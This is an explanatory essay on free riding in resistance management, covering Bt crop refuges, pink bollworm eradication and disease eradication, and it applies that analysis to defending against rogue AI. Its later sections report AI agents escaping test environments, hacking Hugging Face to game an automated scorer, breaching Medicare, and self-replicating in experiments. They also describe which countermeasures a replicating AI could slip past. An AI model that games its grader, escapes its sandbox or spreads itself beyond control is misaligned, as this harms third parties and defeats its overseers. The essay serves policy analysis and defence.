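A farmer can obey the refuge rule and still use more Bt corn than needed. In a field with few rootworms, a bag of 95% Bt seed meets EPA's refuge requirement but brings the farmer little benefit, and it selects for resistance in the rootworms present. Compliance figures don't capture this overuse because they measure whether farmers planted the required refuge, not whether the crop needed protection.

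Iowa State University describes a study of this overuse that combined 12 years of field trials with data on seed use in ten Midwestern states. It found that heavy planting of rootworm Bt corn was making the crop less effective and reducing some farmers' profits. Walter Beckwith's *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt* reports the study's estimate that overuse cost US farmers $1.6 billion. Overuse was worst in the eastern Corn Belt. David Hennessy, one of the economists behind the study, said in Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025) that many farmers planted more than was good even for themselves. Those farmers could save money in the same season by planting less, even if their neighbours did not.

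Resistance has also affected newer products. Tabashnik and Carriere (2025), in *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*, count at least 31 cases worldwide in which resistance has reduced the benefits of a Bt crop. They studied corn that combines older Bt proteins with RNA interference, which switches off a gene the rootworm needs. This corn suffered more damage where rootworms already resisted the Bt proteins. Gassmann had warned in 2021 that this might happen, because RNA interference would have to work largely alone wherever the Bt proteins had failed.

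In March 2026 the US Department of Agriculture's plant health agency, APHIS (2026), released a new Bayer corn variety that targets rootworms from its plant-pest regulations. How long the corn stays effective will depend partly on its refuge, but also on its dose, how common resistance to it already is, and whether farmers plant it in fields with few rootworms.

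## Why people and institutions do not comply

A farmer who plants only Bt maize keeps all of the extra harvest, but if resistant insects evolve in his fields, they will eat his neighbours' maize as well as his own. Economists call the neighbours' loss an external cost because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. Geffersa, Burdon and colleagues (2023) name pesticide resistance as a major example in *The socio-economic challenges of managing pathogen evolution in agriculture*.

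Insects that Bt can still kill and bacteria that antibiotics can still kill are shared resources. A grower who plants no refuge is free riding, because he benefits from the susceptible moths from his neighbours' refuges without helping to maintain them.

Free riding explains some lapses much better than others. A lot depends on how the parties' efforts combine.

### Two ways that contributions combine

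Suppose ten farmers share one population of insects. A refuge costs the farmer who plants it 6, in lost harvest and extra work, and gives 2 to each of the ten, including him. He loses 4 (2 − 6), while the group gains 14 (20 − 6). If all ten plant refuges, each gains 14, but if only nine do, the tenth gains 18. Planting leaves a farmer 4 worse off whatever the others do, so if all ten follow their self-interest, none of them plants a refuge. This is the summed case, in which the benefit depends on the total that everyone contributes.

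Now suppose that complying costs each of ten parties 6, and that each gains 10 only if all ten comply. This is called the weakest-link case. Nobody can free ride, because a party that doesn't comply loses the benefit too, but a party that complies may pay 6 for nothing. If *q* is the probability that the other nine all comply, complying gains a party 10*q* − 6 on average, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is above 60%. If each of the others is 95% reliable, and their lapses are independent, *q* is 0.95⁹, or 63%, and complying is just worthwhile. At 90% reliability, *q* is only 39%, and a cautious party would not comply.

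In the weakest-link case, the more parties there are, the more reliable each must be before complying is worthwhile. The threshold is about 94.5% with ten parties and about 99.5% with a hundred.

The two cases need different remedies. In the weakest-link case, a party will comply if the other nine make a believable promise to comply too. The same promise wouldn't persuade the farmer to plant a refuge, because he would still lose 4 by doing so. He needs a payment or an expected penalty of more than 4. If inspectors visit one farm in ten, the penalty has to be more than 40. A farmer who owned four of the ten farms would gain 8 from each refuge, so he would plant it out of self-interest.

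Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that voluntary contributions fall short by much less under the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets the result for everyone, than when they simply add up. The shortfall is worst under the "best shot" rule, where only the largest contribution counts, as when one laboratory's new drug would serve everyone. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same order in experiments. The weakest-link rule removes the temptation to free ride, but people may still hold back because they doubt that others will contribute. The players in these experiments contributed in sequence, so they probably had less reason for such doubt than ten parties who must act at once.

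### Patients

A patient with HIV or tuberculosis has little to gain from free riding, since other people's tablets do not treat his infection. If resistance develops, he may harm others by infecting them with the resistant strain, but he already has a self-interested reason to take the drugs.

When such a patient misses doses, the more likely reasons are side effects, the cost of getting to a clinic, or a clinic that has run out of drugs. A tuberculosis patient who already feels well may also underestimate how much the remaining months of treatment would help him. Free drugs, shorter journeys and a steady supply might help with these problems, but fines and appeals to public duty would not. The Cochrane trials found no clear benefit from watching patients swallow their tablets, which is roughly what we would expect if unwillingness was seldom the main obstacle.

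Free riding has more to do with the overuse of antibiotics than with poor adherence. Someone who takes an antibiotic for a cold gets no benefit, because viruses cause colds, but he also loses little. Even if he takes every tablet as prescribed, the drug still selects for resistance among the bacteria he carries, and other people may later catch them.

### Farmers

Refuges are close to the summed case, and farmers' survey answers partly fit it. For *Insect Resistance Management Plans*, Alexander (2006) received replies from 921 Indiana farmers who each grew at least 200 acres of corn. Of the roughly 740 who answered questions about refuges, 61% agreed that refuges would help keep rootworm corn effective, and 56% agreed that refuges benefit all farmers. But only 30% said they would plant one if it were not required, while 32% said they would not and the rest were undecided. Only about a quarter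 of the farmers sampled replied, and they may have cared more about the subject than those who did not.

Alexander also met 18 farmers in three discussion groups. They said a grower might break the rule mainly because it is easier to fill the planter with one kind of seed and because ordinary corn yields less where the pest is bad. Some also thought that a farmer who planted a refuge voluntarily would be at a disadvantage against competitors who did not.

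A refuge can cost a farmer much more in lost yield than in extra labour. One farmer saw Bt corn yield 20 bushels an acre more than ordinary corn in one year. At that difference, a farm with 1,000 acres of corn and a 200-acre refuge would lose 4,000 bushels, worth about $8,000 at the prices of the time. An earlier study had put the extra labour for a refuge at no more than 30 cents an acre, or $300 for the same farm. The gap in yield was much smaller in most years, but the farmer said that if it were 20 bushels every year, growers would be tempted to plant only Bt corn and "use your neighbor's crop" as the refuge.

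But free riding can't be the whole explanation. Rootworm beetles stay so close to where they hatched that a refuge mainly protects the farmer who plants it. If free riding were the main problem, farmers should have complied more often with the rootworm rule than with the corn-borer rule, but in 2008 they complied slightly less often.

A self-interested farmer might skip even a refuge that protects his own land, because the benefit comes years later if at all, and he may expect to buy a newer product by then. Some farmers do not comply because they do not know the rules. Alexander cites a survey in Minnesota and Wisconsin in which knowing the requirements strongly predicted following them. The Indiana farmers also wanted simple rules. They called separate refuge plans for two pests in the same seed a "nightmare", and one predicted that a 40% refuge would lead to noncompliance.

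Fear of losing access to Bt seed seems to have kept some farmers complying with the rules. The discussion groups called it a substantial deterrent in 2005, although the seed companies very rarely cut anyone off. The threat may therefore have worked because farmers overestimated how often the companies carried it out, and that kind of deterrent can weaken once people learn how rarely it happens.

Advice alone can change what farmers do if it saves them money straight away. *Genetically Engineered Crops* describes a campaign of workshops and field trials that an Arizona team ran for cotton growers just across the Mexican border. These growers had most of the technology that Arizona growers had but sprayed insecticide far more often. In 2012 they cut spraying by 31% to 40% and insecticide spending by 34%.

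Chinese cotton growers even created refuges without meaning to. Carrière and colleagues describe how, from 2009, many of them switched to second-generation seed from Bt hybrids because it lowered their costs. They did this without a rule requiring it and without having to give anything up for their neighbours. A quarter of the plants grown from this seed lack the Bt protein, so they shelter susceptible insects. Resistance in the pink bollworm then declined.

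Governments could try to do the same thing deliberately. Carrière and colleagues suggest discounts on refuge seed, a tax on Bt seed, or making crop insurance and farm subsidies depend on planting a refuge. They also propose a combined scheme that would fine growers whose refuges were too small and pay those who planted more than required. In the ten-farmer example, any of these would work if it favored planting over not planting by more than 4. Growers might accept the combined scheme more readily than fines alone, particularly if the government paid out more than it collected.

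### Eradicating the pink bollworm

Eradication is close to the weakest-link case, because a pest that survives in one district can spread back to the others. Cotton growers in the south-western United States and northern Mexico nevertheless eradicated the pink bollworm, which became resistant to Bt cotton in India.

Arizona's growers had already managed their refuges fairly well. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* reports that most of them complied from 1996 to 2005, and that ordinary cotton covered more than a quarter of the state's cotton land every year. According to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*, between 70% and 100% of Bt fields complied, depending on the region. The rule was easy to meet, since a refuge could be as small as 5% of the Bt field, and many growers planted one row of ordinary cotton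 for every six to ten rows of Bt cotton.

The growers then stopped trying to preserve susceptible insects and set out to eliminate the pest. The pink bollworm was costing American growers more than $32 million a year when the cotton industry began its eradication programme in 2002, according to the National Cotton Council's *Pink Bollworm Eradication* (2009). The programme used traps to track the moths, Bt cotton to kill the caterpillars, and pheromones to stop the adults finding one another. It later added daily releases of sterile moths, which largely replaced refuges in Arizona. A resistant moth that mated with a sterile one left no offspring, so farmers could plant nearly all their land with Bt cotton. Stopping the releases too early would have been dangerous, because any resistant survivors would then have mated mostly with one another.

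The programme showed that a gap in coverage can set back control elsewhere. In 2006 and 2007, tight budgets limited the supply of sterile moths and delayed its expansion. Traps showed that large numbers of moths were crossing the desert from outside the programme and reinfesting land that growers had already treated. By 2008, growers in every affected part of the United States had voted to join, and the programme also covered neighbouring parts of Mexico. The traps caught their last moth in 2013.

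Growers paid about 80% of the programme's cost and the federal government about 20%. In Arizona, the state legislature's *Pink bollworm eradication program; fee; registration; civil penalties* made the programme depend on a vote. It passed if 66% of those voting approved, or if the growers who approved farmed more than half of the state's cotton land. A cotton council could then charge every grower of ordinary cotton up to $32 an acre, including those who had voted no. It had to waive the fee for Bt cotton, so growers paid only for fields where the pest could still breed. Those who failed to register their ordinary cotton or pay the fee risked a penalty of up to $200 an acre. The council lost the power to charge the fee after four years and had to return any unspent money.

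A binding vote removes the risk of contributing alone in the weakest-link case, because a grower who votes yes has to contribute only if the measure passes, and then the others must contribute too. It also works in the summed case. Ten farmers who would each refuse to plant a refuge alone would each vote for a rule requiring all ten to plant one, because the rule would leave each of them 14 ahead.

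A vote to continue a programme can fail even after the programme has worked. Mississippi State University Extension describes a vote on maintaining the state's programme against the boll weevil, another cotton pest. In one group of counties, 55% of voters supported the programme, but the measure needed more than 66% to pass. The board was surprised, given how successful eradication had been, and scheduled another vote. That success may have contributed to the result, because growers who no longer see a pest may doubt that they still need to pay to keep it out.

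The pink bollworm was also an unusually good target. In Arizona it lives almost entirely on cotton, Bt cotton killed nearly all susceptible caterpillars, and resistance was fully recessive. The Arizona Cotton Research and Protection Council's *Empowering the Arizona Cotton Industry through Research, Crop Protection, and Education* says that its staff mapped every cotton field in the state, so they knew where to act. California's growers already had experience with sterile moths, which, according to *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique*, had kept the pest out of the San Joaquin Valley every season for more than 20 years, beginning in 1968.

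### Audited refuges in Australia

Australian cotton growers faced a problem closer to the summed case. They had to plant refuges every year, with no end date. Carrière and colleagues (2019) judged the growers' system very successful.

Each grower signed a contract with the company that supplied the Bt technology, and the company could refuse seed to growers who broke it. The company checked planting dates, refuges and the end-of-season destruction of surviving insects. It reported the results to the government regulator and to an expert committee run with help from the growers' association. Growers also paid a compulsory research levy, which the government matched, and a dedicated team of advisers helped them put the findings into practice.

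Contracts and inspections alone cannot explain the difference, because American growers have them too. Australia had only one supplier of Bt cotton technology, so a grower who lost access could not switch to a competitor, whereas an American grower can. The Australian growers' association also helped oversee the rules, which American associations do much less. Australian growers had seen the cotton bollworm become resistant to earlier insecticides, which gave them and their politicians a strong reason to act.

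Having one supplier also let Australian growers replace seed quickly. They switched from single-protein to two-protein cotton within one year, and later from two proteins to three just as fast. Where farmers grow old and new versions side by side, insects can adapt to a protein in the old crop, leaving fewer effective proteins in the new one.

A company that is the only supplier of a product has more reason to keep it effective than one with competitors, because it will get more of the future sales. Patents usually last up to 20 years, and this incentive weakens as the patent nears its end or if the company has a replacement ready. The incentive was not enough in South Africa, where few farmers planted refuges even though one company was the only supplier of Bt maize in the early years.

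Comparing a few countries cannot show which part of the Australian system mattered most, but it suggests where the system would be hard to copy. India had more than 7.2 million growers of Bt cotton, far too many to audit as Australia did, and many bought unauthorised seed that came without refuge seed. Carrière and colleagues think seed mixtures would suit India better. In Brazil, refuges were voluntary, and as few as 20% of growers may have followed the advice to plant them.

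In Arizona and Australia, most growers raised the same crop, lost money to the same pests and belonged to organisations that could collect fees. Inspectors could find their fields, and the government backed the rules. Other farming regions with those features could probably copy much of what they did. Little of it would help patients, who have no reason to free ride, although a levy could pay for a steadier supply of drugs.

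### When the parties are countries

Countries that want to eradicate a disease face the weakest-link problem without a government above them. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett sets the target using a standard result from epidemiology, that if each infected person would infect *R*₀ others in a population with no immunity, a country has to immunise at least 1 − 1/*R*₀ of its people to eliminate the disease. For polio, *R*₀ is about 6, so the target is 83%. Every country has to reach it, because even if the world average were 90%, the disease could persist in a country that stayed at 60% and spread again from there. After Botswana eliminated smallpox, for example, the disease came back from South Africa.

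Barrett's model also shows why good faith may not be enough. As other countries eliminate a disease, fewer infections cross the border, so the last country has less to gain from eliminating it too. In the ten-party example, suppose nine have complied and the tenth would gain 5 from complying, at a cost of 6. Complying would leave it 1 worse off, even though the other nine would gain 90 between them. A promise from the nine would not change its decision, but a payment of 2 would, and they could easily afford it.

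Paying the last country works best when the goal is eradication. Barrett points out in *Eradication versus control* that rich countries get a lasting return if a disease disappears, because they can stop vaccinating. Keeping the disease at a low level brings no such return. Each country's efforts also protect its neighbours, which then have less reason to vaccinate, so control is closer to the summed case.

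Smallpox fits only part of this theory. The United States saved about $150 million a year once it could stop vaccinating, while international funding for the programme came to about $100 million over roughly ten years. The United States would have gained even if it had provided all of that funding itself. Yet in the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash, and the programme nearly failed for lack of money. The failure of earlier eradication campaigns, especially against malaria, had made governments doubt that this one would work. But doubt alone does not easily explain why contributions stayed low even after the programme had shown that eradication was possible.

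Poor countries generally had enough to gain from eliminating smallpox. India stood to gain about as much as the United States, and eliminating the disease there cost it only about $17 million extra. But India and many other countries had already tried on their own and failed because they lacked the technical and managerial skills. They needed help more than a reason to comply, as patients do when their clinic has run out of drugs.

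Other countries have few ways to compel a country that can act but would rather not. WHO can adopt regulations to stop diseases spreading between countries, but it cannot punish a government that ignores them. It has sometimes relied on publicity instead, issuing travel alerts during the SARS outbreak and naming countries and provinces that were falling behind in the polio campaign. A vote of other countries cannot compel a state that refuses, unlike the vote that required Arizona growers on the losing side to pay.

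## What countermeasures against rogue AI ask of cloud providers and states

Like eradicating a disease, defending against rogue AI would depend both on companies and people that a government can compel and on other governments, which nobody can compel. The threat most like an infection is rogue replication, in which a rogue AI copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running. To do this, it needs computers and a copy of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

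As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a rogue AI population sustaining itself outside a laboratory, but researchers have seen AI systems carry out the necessary steps in test networks.

### What the experiments found

In May 2026, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an experiment in which AI agents had to break into a chain of computers and set up a working copy of a model on each. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that within a year the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. The researchers told the models to replicate and chose targets full of security holes, so the results provide little evidence about how often a model would try this unprompted or how it would fare against a well-defended network.

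*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a second experiment, led from the University of Toronto, with a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues ran the worm on a freely downloadable model small enough for a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days each time. On average it took control of 23 machines and installed itself on 20 of them (62% of the network). It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm needed no account with an AI company, because it ran the model on machines it had taken over.

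The Toronto team had planted common flaws in its network and deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. Real defenders might catch such a worm sooner, but a criminal could add those features.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, then looked at much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported that models with up to 30 billion weights could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when stringing them together. A larger downloadable model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Notes left by earlier copies for later ones raised small models'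 success at one step from 45% to as much as 84%. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

The team also ran a 26-billion-weight model on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced less than half a token, or word fragment, per second, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. At that speed, a 300-token paragraph takes more than ten minutes.

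Such a population would also grow slowly, since each copy would take a day or more. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days, it would take about nine weeks (21 doublings) to grow from one to two million. That is roughly the size of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes. Anthropic's researchers estimate that a network of that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many data centres use.

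Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's test software had launched the models and prompted them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. This is a fair criticism of the test as evidence about models' ability to break into machines, because Anthropic had made that easy. The Toronto worm did have to break in, though only through flaws that its makers had planted.

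Other sceptics point to the size of the best models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that an AI takeover of the internet was unlikely soon because few computers could host the most capable models, which need enormous data centres. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, contrasts this with a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that such a takeover could be six to twelve months away. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention, and that criminals using AI were the more pressing worry.

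These arguments are strong for the largest models but weaker for the small ones in the Toronto and Anthropic tests. For now, models small enough to hide make many mistakes, and the most capable models need a data centre. Small models are improving quickly, so this protection may not last.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve, and the models got out of their test environment.

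OpenAI asked two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, to investigate the period from 7 to 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

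The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 20 July.

This was not rogue replication. Forlini mentions no copies of the models running outside OpenAI's systems, so the company could presumably stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. Some experts would not call the agents rogue. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told the Associated Press that they had done what OpenAI trained them to do, in a badly secured test environment. But the incident is good evidence that a leading developer can fail to notice for a week that its own models are attacking someone.

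An AI system would be harder to shut down if it had moved to computers rented from another company. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described this possibility to the Associated Press. The developer could no longer switch the system off, and whoever was paying for the computers might not know it was there.

### Who would have to act

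*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts AI agents by who can govern them. An organisation can control the agents it runs itself, and several organisations can agree on rules for a platform they share. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents, so controls depend on shared infrastructure and collective action. Rogue AI is an extreme version of the last case, because no organisation would be responsible for it.

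Six kinds of countermeasure could deny a rogue AI what it needs, and different parties would have to apply each one:

| Countermeasure | What it denies a rogue AI | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Computers it could rent | Cloud providers and companies that resell their services |
| Detection and account suspension | Computers and AI services it already uses | Cloud providers and companies that sell access to models |
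| Software patching | Ways into other people's computers | Software makers, and everyone who runs the software |
| Protection of weights | Copies of the most capable models | AI developers and the data centres they use |
| Payment controls | Money for computing power | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Network blocking | Contact between copies, and room to spread | Internet providers, and states that can give them orders |

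#### Customer checks

In a know-your-customer check, a cloud provider verifies who is renting its computers. If one provider does not check, a rogue AI that others have turned away can rent there. Even if every provider checked, but each accepted 5% of false identities, an AI that applied to 50 providers would have a 92% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), unless the providers warned one another.

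But a single lax provider has a limited number of computers to rent, so checks at the largest providers could keep a rogue population small even if they could not prevent one. Prevention is a weakest-link problem, but limiting the population's size is closer to the summed case, because each provider that checks reduces the computing power available to rogue AIs.

#### Detection and account suspension

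A provider that notices a rogue AI running on its computers can also suspend it. If ten providers each host 100 copies and nine of them suspend the accounts, the 100 copies at the tenth survive. If those copies can still double every three days, there will be 1,000 again in about ten days. To grow, they need more computing capacity at the tenth provider or elsewhere, so suspension works much better when the other nine also stop the AI from opening new accounts.

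*Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, describes agents that consist of a few text files and rely on an outside language model for their reasoning. Their files are far easier to copy than model weights, but the agents would need an account with the company that sells access to the model, and that company could cut off every copy it identified. The agents could switch to another company's model if that company kept serving them.

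#### Patching

Free riding is less of a problem with patching than with refuges, because an owner who installs a patch protects their own computer whether or not anyone else does. But many owners lack the staff or money to install patches quickly. Ortutay reports that patching software and building defences can take years at schools, hospitals and water systems. Owners also cannot patch a device if its maker never issues a patch. Each unpatched computer is a possible base for attacks on others.

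Patching one flaw would not have stopped the Toronto worm, because it worked out a separate attack for each machine. Its makers suggest using a version of the same system to find and patch weaknesses before a worm can exploit them, and isolating parts of a network from one another to slow a worm's spread.

#### Protection of weights

One security failure can put a model's weights permanently beyond its developer's control, because whoever holds the stolen weights can copy them again. If 20 developers each had an independent 2% chance of losing a leading model's weights to theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰).

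A developer can also publish its model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 and Google did with the model that Anthropic ran on the TV boxes. Other developers' security doesn't keep those models out of reach. A state that restricted publication would gain little if developers in another state released equally capable models.

#### Payment controls

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges could freeze accounts that pay for a rogue AI's computers. If one exchange refused, the AI could try to move its money there, although the others could refuse to deal with that exchange. Payment controls would do nothing against the Toronto worm, which ran entirely on stolen computing power.

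According to Longterm Wiki, METR estimated in 2024 that rogue agents could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5% of the market in business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to divert payments. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each H100, $200 million would rent about 11,400 of them for a year.

#### Network blocking

Stanciuc reports that internet providers could detect a spreading model because it would send large files between devices that do not normally communicate. The file in the Palisade experiment was about 119 gigabytes, which would take more than two and a half hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Providers that detected such a transfer could quarantine the infected customers.

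If one provider did nothing, its customers' infected devices would stay online and could keep attacking devices elsewhere. Other providers could block all traffic from it, but that would also cut off thousands of people whose devices were not infected. States would face the same choice on a larger scale. Thickstun gave the example of copies that reappear in Russia, where responders cannot reach them, after being shut down elsewhere.

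### The hardest places to cover

A small hosting company may not have the staff to investigate its customers, or much reason to turn one away. Even careful checks would miss some rogue AIs. METR concluded in 2024 that AI agents could obtain many processors through shell companies, or buy them from ordinary shops and avoid cloud providers altogether.

Decentralised computing markets are harder still to police, because no company runs them that could check customers or suspend accounts. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses Moltbunker, a project that claims to let AI agents run and copy themselves across such a network "without centralized gatekeepers". According to the essay, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year. A state could still act against people who contribute computers to such a market, if it could find them and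 they lived within its borders.

Hijacked household devices involve no customer, account or payment, so three of the six countermeasures do not apply to them. The owner of a hijacked TV box may not notice anything wrong if it still plays films. The danger is limited because the devices are weak. METR treated the equivalent of 10,000 H100s as a dangerous scale. If two million devices are equivalent to 40 H100s, a rogue population would need 500 million devices to reach that scale. A much smaller network could still do damage through ordinary hacking, and could keep a model in existence until it found better hardware.

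A developer can stop distributing a model, and hosting sites can remove it, but neither can delete the copies people have already downloaded to their own computers. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay".

METR had reached a similar view by 2024, judging that the authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down "stealth" clusters of processors if the agents running them had the skills of a cybersecurity expert. It saw no decisive barrier to a population of rogue agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. But its researchers disagreed about whether agents that could only just replicate would ever reach a dangerous scale. The 2026 experiments give more reason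 to think that agents can copy themselves, but they did not test whether agents could run a hidden data centre for months while the police looked for it.

### RAND on enforcement and emergencies

Customer checks and similar rules may also become less effective as AI gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models how more people and organisations want a dangerous capability as its price falls. For example, 10 groups might be willing to pay $100 million for it and 1,000 might pay $1 million. If the price fell from $100 million to $1 million, the authorities would have to watch a hundred times as many groups under the same rules.

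Sytsma concludes that export controls and rules on access to cloud computing provide protection for only a limited time. They last longer if the cost of enforcing them grows slowly with the number of people to monitor. An automated check that every large cloud provider runs on each new customer might meet that condition, but sending investigators to suspicious companies would not. Sytsma recommends using the time to build other defences, especially around the scarce inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm.

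RAND has also studied what would happen if prevention failed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found that governments and companies had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little outside checking. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers agree on escalation procedures and practise them, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory. They also warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it.

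RAND's exercises suggest that governments would struggle even to decide whom to respond to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US national security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible, because in the scenario it had already spread so widely. Participants wanted a detailed plan, tougher infrastructure and faster ways to analyse an attack in place before the crisis.

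*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by RAND's Michael Vermeer, considers three last resorts: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth, a worldwide internet shutdown, and other AI systems built to hunt the rogue one or displace it from its computers. None looked dependable, and the first two would do great harm to everyone else. A shutdown would also need the cooperation of almost every state, since copies of the AI could survive wherever the network stayed up.

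### The duties that exist today

Few of the six countermeasures are legal duties aimed at rogue AI. The US Commerce Department came close to creating one in January 2024, when it proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without making the rule final. President Trump then revoked the order behind the reporting requirement, but not the one behind the identity checks, which dated from his first term. Even if the rule had become law, an AI using a stolen American identity might have avoided the checks, and the rule would not have bound independent foreign providers.

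The European Union has binding powers over the companies that supply AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers put pressure on developers to secure and monitor their models. They give the Commission little power over a small hosting company that rents computers to a rogue AI, or over a model whose developer has no business in Europe.

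The first big test of the EU law may come soon. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers such tests (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). If they are right, an incident like the one at Hugging Face would fall outside the strongest powers that any of these governments has.

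The main US arrangement is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government is due to set minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. These measures could improve detection and the protection of model weights at those six companies. But Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the world's three largest cloud businesses, are not among them, and the commitments do not cover customer checks.

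There is even less coordination between states. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Such a channel could help with the attribution problem in RAND's exercise, because each government could tell the other that an attack was not its own. It would work only if the country where an incident began had noticed it and was willing to admit it, and the other country believed the message.

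### Australia's late warning

Without a reliable duty to notify, a government can learn of a breach months after it happens. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

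Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack within days, before the developer knew that its models were responsible. The Australian government depended on someone else to tell it. The EU, US and Chinese arrangements would not have changed that, because none requires a developer to warn a third country's government.

The breach involved no known replication, and the delay seems to have done Australia little harm. The same delay could have mattered far more with a replicating system. At least two months passed between the breach and the warning, and a population that doubled every three days could grow about a millionfold in that time if it did not run out of computers.

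## Partly adopted defences on the internet

Cloud providers and states have acted together against criminals' software and websites for about twenty years, but they have never had to do so against a replicating AI. Each company or government controlled only part of the response to criminals, and some did not participate.

Much of this record concerns botnets, which are networks of infected computers that an operator controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The operator sends orders from control servers, which the infected machines often find through domain names such as example.com. A domain registry keeps the list of all names with a particular ending, such as .com or .uk, so it can block one of those names for the whole internet. A takedown removes a website, server or domain name that criminals use. Takedowns are harder against bulletproof hosting, in which a company rents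 out servers and ignores complaints about its customers.

After a takedown, operators may move to a provider that does not apply the countermeasure, which wider coverage would help prevent. They may also redesign their software so that the countermeasure no longer works. This is closer to resistance, because every new copy inherits the change, and extending the same countermeasure to more providers may achieve little. Sometimes operators do neither, and the threat stays suppressed.

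*Marked for Disruption* (2021), which tracked malicious software through download records from 2015 and 2016, notes that few studies had followed what operators did after a takedown. The best-documented cases are famous, so botnets that disappeared without much notice are probably under-represented.

### Phishing sites and unshared lists

A phishing site imitates a bank's website to steal customers' passwords. Banks hire specialist companies to get these sites removed. In 2008 the companies believed they did this within hours, but researchers had measured average site lifetimes of a few days. Moore and Clayton (2008) tried to explain the difference in *The consequence of non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*. They analysed six months of lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two takedown companies.

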